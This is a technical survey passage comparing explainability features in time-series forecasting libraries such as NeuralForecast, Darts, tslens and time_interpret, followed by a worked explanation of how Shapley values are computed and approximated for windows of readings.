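The comparison also favors KnowIt because it covers only toolkits that build models, which excludes explainer libraries such as TSInterpret. Another explainer library, time_interpret (Enguehard, 2023), extends Captum with several attribution methods made for time series and works with any PyTorch model. It also has tools for evaluating attributions, whether or not the true ones are known, and KnowIt has no equivalent yet. time_interpret is probably the better choice for someone who already has a trained PyTorch model and wants to compare explanations of it.

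NeuralForecast has also added the feature attributions that its users requested in 2025. Nixtla documents an `explain` function that returns forecasts along with attribution scores for each model. Integrated gradients is one of the available methods. NeuralForecast users therefore have much less reason to switch to KnowIt.

Which models a toolkit can explain matters more to users than whether interpretation is its developers' "main focus". KnowIt does well by this measure. Its developers designed it so that users can interpret every model, including networks they wrote themselves, and importing such networks is part of normal use. The tradeoff is that users get less help with forecasting. KnowIt's developers say it supports regression and classification directly but forecasting only indirectly, as a kind of regression, whereas forecasting is the main purpose of most rival toolkits.

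### Limits and adoption

KnowIt wraps only three of the 16 methods that Captum's *API Reference* lists for scoring a model's inputs. All three compare the input with a baseline and use the network's internals, and two are versions of DeepLIFT. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a method like occlusion, which hides part of the input and records how the output changes. KnowIt also has limited tools for making sense of thousands of scores. It can draw heat maps, and its developers list further visualisations under "coming soon".

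The data must be evenly spaced in time, which rules out many raw hospital records, since doctors order blood tests as needed, not hourly. KnowIt can split a series at its gaps or fill the gaps by interpolation. Filling complicates the explanations, because interpolated values get attribution scores just as measured ones do. Linear interpolation also draws a line between the readings on either side of a gap, so a filled value can contain information from a later reading. A forecasting model might then get credit for using a "past" value that nobody could have known at the time.

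A more serious gap is that Theunissen and colleagues have not published a test of whether KnowIt's explanations are faithful to its models. The methods come from Captum and have their own literature, but a correct method can still give misleading scores for a particular network, baseline and dataset. Early in the project, Davel and colleagues planned a testbench that would generate artificial series with known relationships between the variables. Users would train a model on these series with KnowIt or another system and extract explanations, which the testbench would compare with the known relationships. They could also set how the variables depend on each other and on time, to make the data more realistic. The documentation still lists the testbench as "coming soon".

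Few people seem to have used the toolkit so far, although the available figures are old. In about August 2025, a month after the paper appeared, Theunissen and colleagues' code repository had nine stars (GitHub's rough equivalent of bookmarks) and no forks (copies that other developers make to work on). Eight of its ten issues came from Theunissen or the group's own account. Users had to copy the code and set up its environment by hand because there was no installation package. The repository's citation file refers to version 1.0.0, but the developers had published no numbered release. To reproduce someone else's KnowIt explanations, a researcher would therefore first have to find out which version of the code that person had used.

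## How do other time-series libraries provide explanations?

KnowIt has few users so far, unlike its larger rivals. Pepy.tech recorded 9.4 million downloads of Darts by late 2026, including automated ones. Darts and NeuralForecast both started as forecasting libraries and added explanations later, one model family at a time. Other packages, such as TSInterpret and tslens, only explain models trained elsewhere.

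### NeuralForecast's 85 scores for one forecast

At first, NeuralForecast offered explanations for only one of its networks, the Temporal Fusion Transformer. According to the release notes on ecosyste.ms, version 1.7.5 added interpretability for this network, and version 1.7.6 fixed a failure in feature importance for models with only historical covariates. Version 3.1.0 added the general `explain` function in September 2025, about six months after a user asked for it on Nixtla's forum. The function prepares data the same way as for an ordinary forecast and uses Captum to calculate attribution scores. Nixtla still describes it as a beta feature.

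Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models* works through an example with monthly passenger numbers for two airlines. The model is N-HiTS, a neural network that here reads 24 months and forecasts the next 12. Each forecast value depends on four kinds of input:

| Input | Values the model reads | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Past passenger numbers | 24 months | 24 |
| Passenger numbers one year before each of those months | 24 months | 24 |
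| Trend, a covariate with known future values | 24 past and 12 future months | 36 |
| Which airline it is | One fixed value | 1 |
| Total | | 85 |

The function returns 109 scores for each forecast value. The network also receives a marker for whether each past passenger number is available, and each marker has its own score. The tutorial adds the two scores for each month together, which leaves 85 per forecast value, or 2,040 across both airlines and all 12 horizons.

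Nixtla plots the 85 scores for the first airline's first forecast month as a waterfall, a chart that starts at the baseline prediction, moves up or down by each score, and ends at the forecast. Nixtla has published two versions of this example with the same data, settings and random seed, but the numbers differ:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prediction | 396.163 | 396.092 |
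| Forecast | 418.631 | 412.804 |
| Sum of the 85 scores | 22.468 | 16.712 |

The baseline prediction hardly changed, but the sum of the scores fell by about a quarter. Nixtla doesn't give a reason. A newer software release or a different computer could have changed the training result, since training lasts only 20 steps here. Saving the trained model is safer for anyone who may need to reproduce an explanation later, because the script and the seed may not be enough.

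The tutorial uses integrated gradients, and NeuralForecast's default baseline for that method is an input of all zeros. The chart's starting value, 396, is the model's forecast for that artificial input. It is easy to misread as an average over real inputs because the chart comes from the SHAP package, which labels the starting value E[f(X)], meaning the average prediction.

The scaling probably explains the baseline prediction of 396, which a model would be unlikely to make for an airline with no passengers. The tutorial uses a "robust" scaler, which normally subtracts the median of each window, so that zero stands for a typical month in the last two years. If that happens here, the 85 scores explain only why the forecast is 17 above a typical recent month. The other 96% of the forecast is in the baseline prediction. Past readings helped to set that level through the median, but the scores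 leave out this contribution.

The input names can also be misleading. The plotting code numbers the past passenger figures from the start of the window, which appears to run from the oldest month to the newest. If so, `y_lag1` is the figure from 24 months before the forecast, although most forecasters would take "lag 1" to mean the month just before it.

Some measurements also enter the model twice. The window's first 12 passenger numbers appear once as past values and again as the "one year before" values of the later 12 months, so each has two scores, in different groups. When Nixtla sums the scores by group to make the chart easier to read, it splits the credit for each of these measurements between the bar for past values and the bar for the historical covariate. To see how much a particular month mattered, the user has to add its two scores.

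### What the additivity check catches

Nixtla's code checks that the scores are additive, meaning that the baseline prediction plus all the scores equals the model's forecast. The two agree to within 0.1% for all 24 forecasts (12 months for each of two airlines).

This check is useful but less strict than it sounds. For a forecast of 412.8, a tolerance of 0.1% is about 0.41. The scores in that forecast add up to only 16.7, so their sum could be off by about 2.5% and still pass. The check would also pass if the method had given January's credit to June, however large the mistake, because the sum would be the same.

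The additivity check would also miss an error that users of the earlier tutorial could easily make. Nixtla has since changed the order in which `explain` arranges the covariate scores. The old plotting code still runs, but it plots only one of the 36 trend scores and one of the 24 historical covariate scores, so the chart shows 27 scores instead of 85, with no error message. The additivity check would still pass because it adds up each whole block of scores regardless of how they are arranged. To catch the mistake, the user has to add up the plotted scores.

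### Models NeuralForecast explains only in part

NeuralForecast offers integrated gradients, Shapley value sampling and a faster gradient method that isn't additive. The current list of options also includes LIME and KernelSHAP, which Nixtla's guide to choosing a method doesn't discuss. Not every model works with every option:

- **Multivariate models.** The tutorial's introduction still says that `explain` supports only univariate models, but a later part applies it to a multivariate one. There, each airline's forecast also depends on the other airline's inputs, which doubles the number of scores for one forecast value from 85 to 170. This allows a user to see whether the first airline's past numbers affected the second airline's forecast.
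- **Recurrent models.** Some of these can forecast one month, feed the result back in as an input, and then forecast the next. Integrated gradients, the default method, isn't available in this mode. It does work if the same type of network forecasts all months directly.
- **Locally scaled models.** If the user has NeuralForecast scale each series before training, the scores stay in scaled units and no longer add up to the forecast. NeuralForecast issues a warning. Nixtla considers the relative sizes of the scores still valid, which is reasonable within one series. Between two airlines of very different size, a score of 0.5 could stand for very different numbers of passengers.
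- **Models that predict a distribution.** The function can't explain a network trained to output the parameters of, say, a normal distribution. It can explain one that predicts quantiles, though by default it explains only the median. The user has to request the lower and upper bounds.

None of these limits is severe on its own, since most have a workaround. But several workarounds require retraining the model with different settings, so it helps to choose the explanation method before training.

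### Darts and the Zurich electricity example

Darts first provided explanations for models that are easier to interpret. Unit8's *Shap Explainer for SKLearnModels* describes an explainer that accepts only models in the style of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning without deep networks. These include linear regression and ensembles of decision trees. Unit8's *Changelog* also lists a `TFTExplainer`, which plots the built-in weights of the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network. Neither explainer covered TiDE, so the forum poster had to write their own code.

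According to Unit8's *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, `ShapExplainer` now works with any of Darts' scikit-learn-style or PyTorch models, including time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many series. The extension isn't in Unit8's changelog for any release up to 0.44.1 (5 May 2026), so it probably came later. The package description in Unit8's *darts 0.46.1* (July 2026) still describes Darts only as able to explain "some forecasting models".

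Unit8's example uses four weeks of hourly electricity consumption by households and small businesses in Zurich, with three weeks for training and one for testing. The models read the last 24 hours of consumption, plus the hour of day and day of the week for each of the next 24 hours. That makes 24 + 2 × 24 = 72 inputs. (Unit8's text refers to three future covariates but names two, and only two fit the total.)

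The model forecasts each of the next 24 hours, so one complete forecast has 24 × 72 = 1,728 scores. Darts can also explain every forecast that fits into the test week, which has 145 possible starting hours, for a total of 250,560 scores. A separate function avoids most of that computation for users who need only the latest forecast.

Darts returns the scores as a table with dates and named columns. These are some of the scores for one forecast by the linear regression model, rounded to whole numbers. The columns are consumption readings from 30 August 2022, and the rows are forecast hours on 31 August.

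| Forecast for | Reading at 00:00 | Reading at 01:00 | Reading at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | −106 | −2,582 | +1,693 |
| 01:00 | +3,936 | −9,165 | +589 |
| 02:00 | +908 | −595 | −7,569 |
| 22:00 | +7,623 | −1,418 | +788 |

Unit8 points out that many readings have the most influence on the forecast for the same hour the next day. The table shows this for 01:00 and 02:00. Because the model is linear, each score is a weight multiplied by the reading's distance from its average. That distance is the same throughout a column, so scores within a column differ only because of the weights. The 01:00 reading has about 15 times as much weight in the forecast for 01:00 as in the forecast for 02:00.

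The first column doesn't fit the pattern. The midnight reading has almost no effect on the next midnight's forecast but a large effect, in the opposite direction, on the forecast for 10 p.m. It's hard to think of a reason why electricity use would work this way, so the model probably had trouble separating the inputs. Consumption at midnight and at 1 a.m. tends to rise and fall together, and three weeks of data provide only 457 overlapping training windows. A plain linear regression can then give neighbouring hours large weights that partly cancel. The scores probably describe the model correctly, but some of its weights make little sense.

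Built-in explanations can also show the wrong units. Unit8's plots give consumption in megawatt-hours, but the true unit is almost certainly kilowatt-hours, because a score of −9,165 megawatt-hours for a single hour would be larger in magnitude than Switzerland's average hourly electricity demand.

### Neural networks, foundation models and quantiles in Darts

For PyTorch models, Darts defaults to a version of SHAP that runs the model on altered inputs and compares the forecasts. This method doesn't use any information about the network's layers, so one explainer can cover many networks. Darts 0.42.0 and later can also wrap more than 30 networks from NeuralForecast as ordinary Darts PyTorch models, so `ShapExplainer` should accept them too.

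Unit8 demonstrates less than this. The only PyTorch network in its example is DLinear, which is about the easiest neural network to explain because it just splits a series into a trend and a remainder and applies a linear layer to each. Unit8 lists Amazon's foundation model Chronos-2 as supported but doesn't run it. Explaining a foundation model could be slow, since SHAP has to run the model many times for each explanation and these models can be large. TimesFM 2.5, another one in Darts, has 200 million parameters. A user would be wise to time a single forecast before requesting all 145.

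The example's treatment of quantiles may be its most useful feature for practical forecasting. Unit8 trains a second DLinear model to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of consumption. The range between the outer two should contain 80% of the actual values, and in the test week it contained 79.2%. Darts scores each percentile separately, so one forecast has 5,184 scores. In Unit8's heat map for the 90th percentile, consumption at the same hour the day before is again important.

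A grid operator who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast range is so wide needs scores for its width, because scores for the upper bound alone don't explain the uncertainty. With Shapley values, an input's score for the difference between two outputs is the difference between its scores for each, so the operator can subtract each input's score for the 10th percentile from its score for the 90th. If a high reading this morning raises both percentiles by 500, its score for the width is zero, because it moves the whole range up but leaves the forecast as uncertain as before.

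### Why Twiga's averages can hide an effect

Twiga, a smaller forecasting library, also offers SHAP. Its *Feature Attribution (SHAP)* lists support for linear models and several kinds of tree-based models, but not for the library's own neural networks. Twiga's developers plan to add gradient-based attribution for those networks. A suitable method already exists, since Flow Forecast, a PyTorch library that began with river flow forecasting, applies the SHAP package to neural networks.

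Twiga's example model reads a week of hourly values and forecasts the next 24 hours. Unlike Darts and NeuralForecast, Twiga averages the scores over all 24 forecast hours, so each input has one score. This is much easier to read, but positive and negative scores can cancel because Twiga averages them before dropping their signs to rank the inputs. An input that raises the evening forecast and lowers the next morning's can therefore look unimportant, as in the forum poster's code.

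### Libraries that only explain

Explainer libraries rely on other software for forecasting. They are useful to people whose model comes from a research paper, an older project or their own code, because Darts and NeuralForecast can't explain such a model unless someone adapts it first.

Höllig and colleagues' TSInterpret is for classifiers, so it is of little help with a task like a 24-hour forecast. Users can request attributions or counterfactuals through a single interface, which makes it easy to try both. One of its counterfactual methods, CoMTE, replaces whole variables of a series with those of a real example from another class. If replacing one of a heart recording's 12 channels changes the label from abnormal to normal, the doctor knows which channel to examine first. None of the modelling libraries described here offers anything similar.

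Enguehard's time_interpret combines attribution methods, datasets and evaluation metrics in one package. Some of the datasets contain real records, such as those of hospital patients, while others are artificial, with important inputs that are known in advance. The artificial datasets make it the most useful of these libraries for checking whether an explanation is accurate, because a researcher can train a network on one, run several attribution methods and compare their scores with the known important inputs. Forecasting takes more manual work, because users need to select each horizon they want to explain.

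The newest of the three, tslens, appeared in August 2026. Md Khairul Islam built it on Captum and time_interpret, and it offers more than a dozen methods. It accepts any PyTorch model that takes a block of time steps and variables and returns predictions. In Islam's example, the input is 16 windows, each with 96 time steps and seven variables. For each window, tslens returns a separate set of 672 scores for each predicted value, so users can inspect a single horizon without extra code. tslens also has tested recipes for recent forecasting networks, including some that contain a large language model.

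Several of its settings affect what users see:

- The example uses a method called WinTSR, which first scores the time steps and then examines the variables within them. With the threshold at 0.5, it skips the less relevant half of the time steps in the second stage. This saves time, but an empty area in the heat map may only mean that WinTSR never examined the individual variables there.
- For networks from TSlib, a collection of research models, tslens scores two of the four inputs and treats the other two as fixed context. That context includes the calendar information for the forecast period. If the model predicts low demand because tomorrow is a Sunday, part of that effect will be missing from the scores. In Darts' Zurich example, the day of the week had scores of its own.
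- The current version normalises scores differently from the one behind the published results. Users who want to reproduce those results have to turn on an option called `legacy_normalize`.

In Islam's own comparison, tslens gets a tick in all five rows, while Captum, time_interpret and TSInterpret do worse. As with KnowIt's comparison, the result depends on which rows are included. Islam's table has no row for evaluation metrics, a strength of time_interpret, or for counterfactuals, a strength of TSInterpret. The table below includes both.

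| Library | What it explains | Methods | Models | Separate scores per horizon | Tests of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralForecast | Forecasts, including quantiles | Gradient-based, Shapley-based, LIME | Its own neural networks, with some exceptions | Yes | Additivity check in the tutorial |
| Darts | Forecasts, including quantiles | SHAP | Its own scikit-learn-style and PyTorch models, including foundation models | Yes | None in the example |
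| Twiga | Forecasts | SHAP | Its own linear and most tree-based models | No, averaged | None documented |
| TSInterpret | Classifications | Attributions and counterfactuals | Classifiers trained elsewhere | Not applicable | Not its focus |
| time_interpret | Any model output | Captum's methods and others made for time series | Any PyTorch model | User selects each one | Datasets and metrics |
| tslens | Forecasts and classifications | More than a dozen attribution methods | Any PyTorch model with a suitable input format | Yes | Available through time_interpret, which it requires |

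### What integration gains and costs in practice

Unit8 now lists TiDE among the models that `ShapExplainer` accepts, so the forum poster's attempt to explain a TiDE model by hand can be compared with a built-in method. The built-in method replaces a long script with a few lines of code and avoids the script's main errors. It takes ordinary Darts series, so users no longer have to unpack batches or call private functions. It also explains each forecast hour separately, whereas the forum code added the hours together. If the model predicts quantiles, Darts explains them directly instead of drawing random samples, which would add noise to the scores.

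In return, users depend on the library's developers to keep the explanations correct as the surrounding code changes. Unit8 has had to fix Darts's explanation code several times. Version 0.33.0 corrected plot titles that gave the wrong horizon for models whose forecasts start later than the next time step. Version 0.36.0 fixed the default SHAP method for three tree-based models.

Errors elsewhere in a library can also affect the explanations. Unit8 reports that, until version 0.41.0, one of Darts' data-preparation tools could mislabel categories without an error message, for example as `City_US` instead of `Country_US`. An attribution that used those labels would have named the wrong variable. Private scripts have such bugs too, but when one person finds a bug in a shared library, it gets fixed for everyone.

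Darts users have to update to get this feature, since versions 0.44.1 and older apparently can't explain neural networks with SHAP. Those versions made up at least a third of Darts downloads in the most recent quarter covered by pepy.tech. Many of the downloads come from automated systems, but companies often have good reasons to keep an old version, since an update can break a working forecast. Darts 0.44.0, for instance, can't load certain ensemble models saved with earlier versions. A separate explainer such as tslens lets users add new explanation methods without changing the forecasting software.

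However, tslens can't prepare the data for the user. Islam advertises that it has "no dataset format to conform to", which makes it easy to adopt but also means it has no record of how the user scaled the readings. It also can't detect when someone has passed in the wrong week.

Staying inside one library also limits the choice of attribution method. Darts's `ShapExplainer` can estimate Shapley values in several ways, but a user who wants to compare them with integrated gradients needs another tool. NeuralForecast users can switch between the two methods by changing one setting, if the model supports both. If the methods disagree about an important forecast, the user knows to check further before relying on either.

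For everyday forecasts from a supported model, the built-in function is the better starting point because it leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. Someone who trained their own network, or who has to defend an explanation to a regulator, has more reason to use time_interpret or tslens. A user can also combine the two approaches by extracting the trained network from the forecasting library and passing it to the explainer. The user then has to prepare the data themselves, so the first step should be to run the extracted network on one window and confirm that it gives the same forecast as the library.

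## How are Shapley values computed for a window of readings?

Darts, Twiga and NeuralForecast can all explain forecasts with Shapley values, which average each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. The model that outputs the larger of two readings is small enough to do this by hand. The readings are 3 and 2, and the baseline is 0 for both. Starting from the baseline, we can put the real readings back in two orders:

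| Order | Credit to the reading of 3 | Credit to the reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, then 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

If the 2 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and the 3 then adds only 1. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for the 3 and 1 for the 2, which sum to the output of 3. With two readings, each Shapley value is the average of the credit from removing that reading (1 for the 3 and 0 for the 2) and the credit from adding it on its own (3 and 2).

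### The formula and what it guarantees

*Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* traces the method to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953 on games in which players cooperate and then have to share a reward. Here the players are the readings and the reward is the model's output. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ readings, and let $v(S)$ be the output when the readings in a subset $S$ have their real values and all others have replacement values. The Shapley value of reading $i$ is

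$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when reading $i$ joins the subset $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the readings in $S$ come before $i$. With two readings, each fraction is one half, so the formula gives the averages in the table.

Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025), in *ShaTS*, list four properties that single out this way of sharing credit. In terms of readings, they are roughly:

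- The scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Game theorists call this efficiency and use the word "additivity" for the last property in this list, which is a common source of confusion.
- Two readings that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- A reading that never changes the output gets a score of zero.
- If one output is the sum of two others, a reading's score for it is the sum of its scores for those two. This is why a grid operator can subtract the scores for the 10th percentile from those for the 90th to explain the width of a forecast range.

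All four hold for any replacement values, including bad ones.

### Too many subsets to try

The temperature example has six readings, so an exact calculation needs the model's output for 2⁶ = 64 subsets, which is quick. A window of 96 time steps and seven variables has 672 readings and 2⁶⁷² subsets, or about 2 × 10²⁰². A computer running the model a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ of them. If the replacement values come from background data, the calculation needs even more runs, because $v(S)$ is then an average over many background windows and each one needs its own run.

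Shapley values are easier to compute for some models. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, a reading changes the output by the same amount no matter when it is added, so one order is enough. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly, and KnowIt's DeepLiftShap approximates the values from a network's internal activity. Methods that use only the network's inputs and outputs have to estimate the values from a sample.

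### Sampling the orders

The simplest estimate follows the definition but uses only some of the orders:

1. Fill the whole window with replacement values and run the model.
2. Put the 672 readings in a random order.
3. Restore them one at a time, running the model after each, and credit every change in the output to the reading just restored.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each reading's credits.

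One ordering of the readings takes 673 model runs and gives one estimate of each reading's Shapley value. If the model forecasts 24 hours at once, the same runs provide the scores for all 24 hours.

The estimates are right on average, but those from any particular set of orders will have some error. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error further by using each random order twice, forwards and then backwards. For the toy model, this covers both orders and gives exactly 2 and 1. This method is also exact for larger models if the readings affect the output only individually or in pairs.

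The table shows typical errors as a percentage of the size of the scores, measured against a much longer run with 128 pairs of orders. The Jena weather data has 336 readings per window, and the exchange-rate data has 192. An LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Model and data | 2 orders, independent | 2 orders, reversed pair | 64 orders, independent | 64 orders, reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Jena | 60% | 22% | 11% | 4% |
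| DLinear, Jena | 67% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Transformer, exchange rates | 164% | 175% | 40% | 36% |

The scores in this test explain the model's squared error, so even the linear DLinear model needs a pair of orders, one the reverse of the other. For the LSTM, 64 orders are probably enough for most purposes, but for the exchange-rate transformer they leave an error of more than a third, and reversing the orders hardly helps. A user can't tell in advance whether 64 orders will be enough. For the 672-reading window, 64 orders would take 43,072 runs for each background window.

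A user can check for this error by repeating the calculation with a different random seed and seeing how much the scores change. Checking that the scores add up will not reveal it. The changes along any single order always sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, so the scores add up however few orders the user draws. In the toy model, a single order might give scores of 3 and 0, which sum to the correct total but are both wrong.

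### Kernel SHAP: the same values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets its estimates by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs. It first draws many subsets of the readings and runs the network on each, with replacement values for the readings left out. It then looks for a baseline value $w_0$ and one weight $w_i$ per reading such that adding up the weights of the readings present comes as close as possible to the network's output:

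$$f(S)\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

The fitted weights are the estimated Shapley values, provided that the regression counts the errors on different subsets in the right proportions. With $m$ readings, a subset of size $s$ has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{s}\,s\,(m-s)}$$

This formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so the fit has to match the baseline prediction and the actual prediction exactly. Of the other subsets, the very small and very large ones get the most weight. In a window of 672 readings, all the subsets with one reading together have about 168 times the weight of all those with 336 readings. Adding one reading to an empty window, or removing one from a full window, shows that reading's effect most clearly.

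In the toy model, $w_0$ is 0 and the two weights have to add up to 3. The remaining subsets contain one reading each, with outputs of 3 and 2, and they count equally. The regression therefore minimises

$$(3-w_1)^2+(2-w_2)^2\quad\text{with}\quad w_1+w_2=3$$

The solution is $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, the same as before.

According to Franco de la Peña and colleagues, the SHAP package's automatic setting draws twice as many subsets as there are inputs, plus 2,048. For 672 readings that is 3,392 subsets, or about five for each unknown weight. This takes much less computation than 64 full orders, but it may not be enough. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) used up to 32,000 subsets per explanation on a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. A typical customer's history had about 139 events. Across ten repeats of the explanation, the standard deviation of the scores was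 1.71 times the mean. Scores near zero inflate this ratio, but it's still a poor result for a method that someone might use to justify blocking an account.

### Merging readings into fewer players

More sampling is one way to reduce the error. Most of the Shapley methods designed for time series instead reduce the number of players, by merging readings that enter and leave the window together. The effect on a window of 96 steps and seven variables is dramatic:

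| What counts as one player | Players | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 672 | 2 × 10²⁰² |
| All variables at one time step | 96 | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Twelve consecutive readings of one variable | 56 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| One variable over the whole window | 7 | 128 |

With seven players, sampling is unnecessary.

TimeSHAP shortens a history by merging its oldest events into a single player. To find where to merge, it places a dividing line just before the newest event and moves it back one event at a time. At each position, it treats everything older as one player and everything newer as the other, so an exact score needs only four subsets. Once the older part's score falls below a chosen tolerance, TimeSHAP merges that part. With a tolerance of 0.025, this shortened the median history from about 139 players to 14, and the spread between runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98. The share of histories short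 enough for an exact calculation rose from 10% to 58%.

In one flagged history of 286 events, TimeSHAP kept the nine newest events as separate players and merged the other 277 into one. The transaction being scored contributed only 0.001 to the fraud score of 0.84. Most of the score (0.48) came from an event four steps earlier, when someone changed the account settings before logging in and making transactions. Fraud analysts recognise this pattern, which an explanation of the current transaction alone would have missed.

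TimeSHAP can also score single readings without treating every reading as a separate player. It first finds the events and variables with large scores, then makes separate players only of the readings where those events and variables intersect. In an example with 60 events and 10 variables, two relevant events and three relevant variables reduce 600 readings to 13 players, made up of six individual readings and seven groups containing the rest.

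Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues object in *WindowSHAP* that old readings can be important. A forecast of electricity demand may depend on the same hour last week, which could be the oldest reading in the window. TimeSHAP would usually cope with this, because it wouldn't merge the older part if that part had a high score, but the user would lose the speedup. Cancellation is a more serious risk. If two old events have large effects in opposite directions, their joint score is close to zero and TimeSHAP merges them, so neither appears in the explanation.

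WindowSHAP merges neighbouring readings of the same variable throughout the series. On hospital records with 120 hourly steps and 62 variables, ten-hour windows reduced 7,440 players to 744 and cut computing time by 80%. Another version starts with long windows and keeps halving those with high scores, which concentrates computation on the important stretches. Nayebi and colleagues think it is an advantage that positive and negative scores cancel within a window, since small scores of opposite sign on neighbouring steps are often noise. That seems right for a steady heart rate, but it would be wrong for a model that detects a brief spike by comparing two neighbouring readings.

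To draw a heat map, WindowSHAP divides each window's score equally among its time steps. If both of the toy model's readings were in one window, that window would get the full score of 3 and each reading would get 1.5. The map would look as detailed as one based on single readings, but it wouldn't show which readings within a window mattered more.

### Grouping changes the question

Merging readings takes less computation, but it can change the scores. For example, suppose a slightly larger toy model outputs the largest of three readings, two from an indoor sensor and one from an outdoor sensor. All three readings are 3, and the baseline is 0.

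If each reading is a player, the first one added raises the output to 3 and the others add nothing. Each reading comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a score of 1. The indoor sensor's two readings add up to 2, and the outdoor sensor's one reading gets 1. If each sensor is a player instead, each comes first in half of the orders and gets 1.5.

Both calculations are exact, and in both the scores sum to 3. The scores differ because the indoor sensor has two chances to be added first when its readings are separate players. Each sensor should probably be one player if the goal is to decide which sensor to repair, because otherwise a sensor could get a higher score just by reporting more often. Finding which moment mattered requires separate players for different moments.

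The choice of players can change the scores substantially. Zhao and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with two almost identical variables and measured how much accuracy it lost without both. The pair's scores added up to 104% of that loss when the players were single readings and 347% when they were whole variables. One likely reason is that removing the whole history of one variable while keeping its near-copy produces a window unlike anything in the training data.

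Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested grouping by sensor on data from a small working water-treatment plant, which researchers attacked on purpose. A recurrent network read ten seconds of data at a time and detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test set. ShaTS, their method, can group readings by moment, by sensor or by stage of the treatment process, which reduces 690 inputs to 10, 44 or 6 players. They compared it with running Kernel SHAP on all 690 inputs and adding up the scores afterwards:

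| | ShaTS, grouped first | Kernel SHAP, summed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks traced to the right device | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Attacks traced to the right process stage | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In one attack, ShaTS gave 91.7% of the importance to the attacked sensor, while the summed Kernel SHAP scores gave it 17.8%. Grouping may not explain the whole gap. ShaTS could sample 880 subsets for each device's score, whereas Kernel SHAP could sample 3,428 for all 690 inputs together, so some of the gap could be sampling error that more subsets would have reduced. The attacked device also isn't necessarily the one the network relied on. Tampering with a valve changes the readings of the flow meter next to it, and a correct explanation could point to the meter.

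### Letting the data choose the groups

Grouping by sensor or by stage requires someone who knows the plant. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) chooses the groups automatically. It measures how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other in the training data, including non-linearly, and groups closely related variables. For each group, it then cuts the explained window wherever the pattern of values changes. Each player is one group of variables during one of these segments, for example price and trading volume during a market fall.

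On artificial data with known patterns, the areas the method highlighted overlapped the true ones 24.4% more than the best rival's did. In power-system forecasting, it was on average 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP. It did much worse in a test by Zhao and colleagues, where it couldn't separate two variables that mattered at different times. It also took 64.2 seconds, compared with 0.5 seconds for sampling over single readings. It ran the model far fewer times, but finding the groups of variables took longer than everything else. Kim and Park find these groups once and reuse them, so a user who explains thousands of forecasts would spend less time on each.

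A deeper problem is that the groups are based on the data rather than the network. Sunshine and temperature tend to rise together, so they could be grouped as one player even if the network uses only temperature. The explanation then couldn't show that the network ignores sunshine.

Automatic segments also depend on settings that most users never look at. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification (2025)* compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments. One of them, with its default setting, found only one segment. That segment would be the only player and receive the entire score, so the explanation would be useless. Fixed segments of equal length are cruder, but the user can see how the series is divided.

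### Exact scores from two players

Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, go as far as possible in this direction and use two players. They slide a short window along the series. At each position, the readings inside it are one player and all the others are the second. The exact score of the readings inside, $w$, takes four model outputs:

$$\phi(w)=\tfrac12\big[f(x)-f(x\text{ without }w)+f(\text{only }w)-f(x')\big]$$

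This averages the effects of removing a reading and of adding it on its own, the two simple ideas that failed on the toy model. For the reading of 3, it gives ½(3 − 2 + 3 − 0) = 2, which is the Shapley value. TSHAP then averages the scores of all the windows that contain a given time step.

Of the four outputs, those for the full series and the baseline are the same at every window position, so they are computed only once. For a 200-step series, a 20-step window that moves five steps at a time has 37 positions and needs 76 model runs per background series.

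"Exact" in the paper's title applies to each position separately. Because every position is a different two-player game, the final scores don't have to add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. In the example with three readings of 3, a window one reading long gives each reading a score of 1.5, for a total of 4.5 when the output is 3. TSHAP is therefore a poor choice for dividing a forecast into parts, although it can still show which parts of a series matter most.

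Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested it on artificial series with two bursts of sine waves. For the model, they wrote a rule that counts the cycles in each burst and classifies the series by the total. This let them specify the right scores. The table compares the methods on 30 series, where a similarity of 1 means the same pattern as the right scores.

| Method | Similarity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TSHAP | 0.906 | 6.0 s |
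| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 9.3 s |
| WindowSHAP, fixed windows | 0.802 | 534.0 s |
| Order sampling over ten segments | 0.801 | 7.9 s |
| Replacing each of ten segments once | 0.810 | 0.4 s |

TSHAP and sliding WindowSHAP both use overlapping windows and almost tie, so the overlapping windows seem to have helped more than the details of the Shapley calculation. The most surprising result is in the last row, where replacing each segment once was as accurate as sampling orders and about 20 times as fast. But the two bursts contribute separately to the total, so this test had little of the interaction between readings that makes Shapley values worthwhile. TSHAP so far handles only series with one variable.

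### When a reading matters, and for which hour

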